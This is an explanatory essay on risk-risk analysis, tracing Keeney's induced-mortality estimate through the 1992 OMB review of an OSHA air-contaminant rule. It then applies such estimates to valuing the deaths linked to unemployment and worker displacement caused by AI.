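Complying with a safety rule costs money, which people pay through higher prices or lower wages. If lower incomes cause higher death rates, an expensive rule could cause deaths as well as prevent them. *Mortality risks induced by economic expenditures* (Keeney, 1990) presents a model that spreads a cost over families with different incomes and calculates the added deaths. One of its illustrations gave one death for every $7.5 million spent.

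The next year, Judge Stephen Williams cited Keeney's figure in a separate opinion, reproduced by OpenJurist, on a trade union's challenge to a federal rule on shutting off machinery during maintenance. He also cited a study that associated a 1% rise in income with about 0.05% lower mortality. Since regulation reduces incomes, he wrote, stricter rules do not always save lives, and "undue squeamishness may be deadly". He suggested limiting a rule's cost per life saved to the amount of regulatory cost that induces one death. Above that limit, other things equal, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevents. Williams acknowledged that good health also raises earnings, but he did not think this invalidated his argument.

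In March 1992 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules for the president, stopped its review of a proposal to limit air contaminants in construction, shipyards and farming. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, expected the rule to prevent 8 to 13 deaths a year and to cost up to $163 million. OMB assumed one death for every $7.5 million in costs, which gave 22 deaths, and concluded that the rule would cause 8 to 14 more deaths than it prevented.

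Senator John Glenn asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine this. GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992) raises several objections, some much stronger than others.

The most damaging objection concerns causation. Richer people live longer, but this may be partly because they tend to be better educated and because illness makes people poorer. Keeney had acknowledged these complications himself, and he told GAO that he had meant to draw attention to indirect deaths, not to establish how much spending causes one. GAO also pointed out that in his data the risk of death fell steeply with income among poor families but hardly at all above about $20,000 a year in 1980 dollars. A single figure for the spending that causes one death cannot be right if the number of deaths depends so heavily on the incomes of the people who bear the cost.

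GAO's auditors also argued, less convincingly, that even if construction workers paid the whole $145 million that the rule would cost their industry, each of the 5 million would lose $29 a year, too little to harm anyone's health. By Keeney's arithmetic, that loss would raise each worker's risk of death by about 4 in a million. Nobody could notice such an increase, but across the industry it would come to 19 deaths, and the VSL relies on adding up tiny risks in the same way.

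The remaining objections were that OMB had ignored the 31,000 illnesses a year that OSHA expected the rule to prevent, and that the law did not allow the comparison. In 1981 the Supreme Court had interpreted the workplace safety statute as putting workers' health above cost when OSHA limits toxic substances.

Economists went on to produce very different prices. Keeney (1997), in *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations*, used better data and found one death per $5 million if everyone bears the cost equally, or per $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to income. *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, a rival approach from 1994, avoids the correlation between income and death. *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* starts from what people spend on their health:

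spending that costs one life = VSL / share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

If people value a life at $5 million and spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health, it takes $50 million of lost income to cause one death. The paper that made this calculation gives a range of $30 million to $70 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) later put the loss per death between $83.1 million and about $133 million in 2019.

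Under the 1994 range, OSHA's rule would have induced two to five deaths, and so saved lives on balance. OMB's conclusion depended entirely on the estimate its officials used, which Keeney had offered as an illustration.

### One added point of American unemployment

Any estimate of the cost of AI job loss that uses a borrowed coefficient carries the same risk. Suppose AI raises American unemployment by one percentage point for a year. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is 1.7 million more unemployed people. The table uses the same yearly totals of American deaths and suicides as the earlier tables, with the HHS value of $14.1 million.

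| Estimate | Deaths in a year | Cost | Cost per added unemployed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meda and colleagues, suicides among men | 390 more | $5.5 billion | $3,200 |
| Effective Altruism Forum contributor | 37,000 to 48,000 more | $520 to $680 billion | $307,000 to $398,000 |
| Brenner's 2%, applied to today's deaths | 62,000 more | $870 billion | $514,000 |
| Finkelstein and colleagues, all causes | 15,500 fewer | saves $220 billion | saves $129,000 |

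Applying Brenner's 2% to current deaths gives a larger number than it did in the 1970s, because more Americans now die each year. The 2% still comes from a flawed time series, so the second and third rows are for comparison and an assessor should not use them.

The first and last rows both come from better studies. They differ in sign because they count different deaths, so their average would not be a meaningful estimate. With HHS's low and high values, the first row would range from $2.6 billion to $8.4 billion, a small spread compared with the gap between the rows. The last row also needs a version that values life-years. If each averted death adds ten years of life, the saving falls from $220 billion to about $81 billion.

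Cleaner air accounts for at least a fifth of the last row, or about $44 billion, and may account for all of it. In January 2026 EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on some health effects of fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty. According to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), this in effect gave those effects no value in EPA's analysis. An assessor who followed EPA's example would have to leave out much of the benefit of a slump, and it would then be hard to justify keeping the suicides, whose number is also uncertain.

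A worker on the American median wage of $24.43 an hour earns about $48,900 a year, and the $3,200 in the first row is about 7% of that. Counting only the suicides associated with unemployment in the cross-country studies therefore adds little to the cost of a year without pay.

### People displaced, followed over decades

Estimates from displaced workers do not belong in that table because they count deaths over many years among a fixed group of people. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which AI displaces 1.7 million workers once. Each later death is valued at $14.1 million, discounted at 3% a year.

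| Study that supplies the risk | Added deaths a year | Over how long | Total | Present cost per displaced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maczulskij, suicides only | 130 | 10 years | 1,300 | $9,000 |
| Gathmann and colleagues, men and their partners | 935 | 20 years | 18,700 | $115,000 |
| Zellers and colleagues, men and women | 850 | 30 years | 25,500 | $138,000 |
| Sullivan and von Wachter, long-serving men | 2,040 | 20 years | 40,800 | $252,000 |

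For comparison, lost earnings at the median wage come to between $68,000 and $137,000 using Davis and von Wachter's estimate of 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay, or about $36,000 using Haveman and Weimer's 73% of a year's pay. Suicides alone would add modestly to any of these figures. Deaths from all causes could cost as much as the lost earnings, or more, and would dominate the assessment.

These larger figures need reducing. Gathmann's team found no added deaths among displaced women or their husbands, so if half the displaced workers are women, $115,000 falls to about $58,000. Valuing years of life lost instead of lives cuts it by another third, because the men who died lost about 21 years each. The Pennsylvania estimate applies to men with long service at one employer. If a quarter of workers displaced by AI resemble them and the rest have no added risk, $252,000 falls to about $63,000. The figure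 from Zellers and colleagues already covers women, but their study could not adjust for workers' earlier health.

Research on induced deaths, which estimates how much lost income leads to one death, provides a separate check. In today's money, Keeney's 1997 estimate is about $10 million, and Broughel and Viscusi's range is about $105 million to $168 million. If 1,000 displaced workers together lose $68 million to $137 million in earnings, the lost money alone would cause 7 to 14 deaths by Keeney's method and at most about one by Broughel and Viscusi's. Gathmann's team found 11 deaths per 1,000 over twenty years, counting partners, and the Pennsylvania rate comes to 24. If Broughel and Viscusi are right, nearly all of these deaths must come from something other than lost income, such as stress, drinking or lost status, or from differences between the workers that the studies missed. Paying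 displaced workers their old wage would then prevent few of those deaths.

### Errors that are easy to make

Adding the value of deaths to lost earnings can count the same harm twice. Someone who loses $1,000 buys less of everything, including a little less safety and health care. The $1,000 already includes the value of that safety and care, so adding the resulting deaths counts them again. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that lower earnings could explain 50% to 75% of the long-run increase in deaths after job loss in Pennsylvania. If lost earnings already cover that share, only $63,000 to $126,000 of the $252,000 should be added to them.

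This argument assumes that people know what a pay cut does to their health and have chosen their spending accordingly. Few workers can know that a layoff at 40 might shorten their lives by a year, so an assessor can defend adding the deaths in full, provided they say so and also show the smaller figure. Adding the wages a dead worker would have earned later is double counting, because the value of a statistical life (VSL) already covers everything the person would have gained from those years. Adding deaths among workers' partners to Masur and Posner's $260,000 risks the same error, since that figure already includes costs to other people, and an analyst would need to check which ones first.

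Analysts can also miscount jobs. Studies of regulation often compare places where a rule applies with places where it does not. Haveman and Weimer note that such studies overstate national job losses, because some work moves elsewhere. Similarly, multiplying deaths per point of unemployment by a forecast of the jobs that AI removes overstates deaths if the forecast leaves out the jobs that AI creates. A mortality risk estimated from displaced workers, however, should be multiplied by the gross number of people displaced, because that risk already reflects the new jobs that many of them found.

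Haveman and Weimer's figures also give a dollar value for the harm that remains when one person loses a job and another gains one, leaving total employment unchanged. A dismissed worker loses a little under 80% of a year's pay in earnings, while someone hired halfway through a spell of unemployment gains about 30%. The net loss is about half a year's pay, or some $24,000 on the median wage.

Even converting a percentage point of unemployment into a number of lost jobs is easy to get wrong. One extra point means 1.7 million more people unemployed on an average day, but the number of jobs lost over the year depends on how long each person stays out of work. If each spell without work lasts 30 weeks, Haveman and Weimer's rule of thumb for a bad recession, keeping unemployment one point higher for a year takes about 2.9 million spells. Dividing a year's deaths by 1.7 million would then overstate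 the deaths per job lost by about 70%.

Finally, errors grow when an analyst multiplies uncertain numbers. Suppose a forecast of jobs lost to AI and an estimate of deaths per lost job could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the VSL by a factor of 1.8. If the errors are independent, the result could plausibly be wrong by a factor of about five either way, so the top of the range is about 28 times the bottom. Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together gives a range of about 260 to 1, which is too wide because all three numbers are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

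The errors may not be independent, though. If AI displaces people very fast, each of them will probably have more trouble finding work, so a high number of lost jobs would go with a high risk of death per lost job. Multiplying the two central estimates would then understate the average. A range of this kind also cannot allow for a coefficient whose sign is in doubt, as it is for unemployment and deaths from all causes.

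### What an assessor can do

Suppose a hypothetical rule requires companies to keep human staff in call centres, costs $1 billion and permanently prevents 10,000 layoffs. At 1.4 years of median pay per worker, the earnings saved are worth $684 million, which is less than the rule costs. Adding the Finnish estimate for suicide raises the benefit to about $775 million, which is still too little. Counting deaths from all causes instead, at $58,000 per worker, raises it to $1.26 billion, which is more than the rule costs.

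An assessor who leaves deaths out values them at zero, which is probably wrong for displaced men. There are still reasonable grounds for leaving them out. Lost earnings are easier to measure and may already include part of the harm, and a figure for deaths can outweigh everything else in an assessment even when it rests on a handful of studies from other countries and decades. The 1992 episode shows the danger, since a rule that might have saved 8 to 13 lives a year stalled over 22 hypothetical deaths.

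Describing the deaths in words avoids that problem. An assessor can write that displaced workers, especially men with long service, have died at higher rates for years after losing their jobs, that the size of the effect in a new setting is unknown, and that better support may reduce the suicides. This suits broad national forecasts of AI's effects, where nobody knows even how many jobs will be lost, because it doesn't produce a total that depends on a doubtful forecast. It also directs officials' attention to the people who need help. However, ministers and agency heads tend to remember the dollar totals and forget the written description.

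A range makes more sense for a specific decision with a known number of layoffs. The assessor can show suicides alone, the Finnish estimate and the Pennsylvania estimate, each with and without the part that lost earnings may already cover. The break-even point is often the most useful number. Without counting deaths, the call-centre rule's benefits fall $316 million short of its costs, or $31,600 per worker. At $14.1 million per death, the rule is worth its cost if it prevents at least 2.2 deaths per 1,000 workers, after discounting. The Finnish estimate, halved to allow for women, comes to about 4 per 1,000 on the same basis. Officials then have to judge whether at least half of that effect would occur among American call-centre staff, which they can do without agreeing on the exact toll.

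The argument for a central estimate of the mortality cost is that decisions need one. Agencies routinely put single values on uncertain harms, and a best guess above zero will usually be closer to the truth than no entry. The estimate would have to come from data on people who lost their jobs, because deaths per percentage point of unemployment also reflect changes in deaths among drivers and pensioners and from air pollution. It should also use the agency's standard value of a statistical life (VSL). CPSC (2026), the American regulator of consumer products, withdrew its own 2024 guidance on the VSL partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits in support of outcomes the agency wanted. An assessor who chose an unusual value for deaths from AI job loss would invite the same complaint.

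The weakness of a central figure is that other people will use it out of context. Keeney called his calculations very preliminary, but within two years federal officials were dividing the cost of a rule by $7.5 million.
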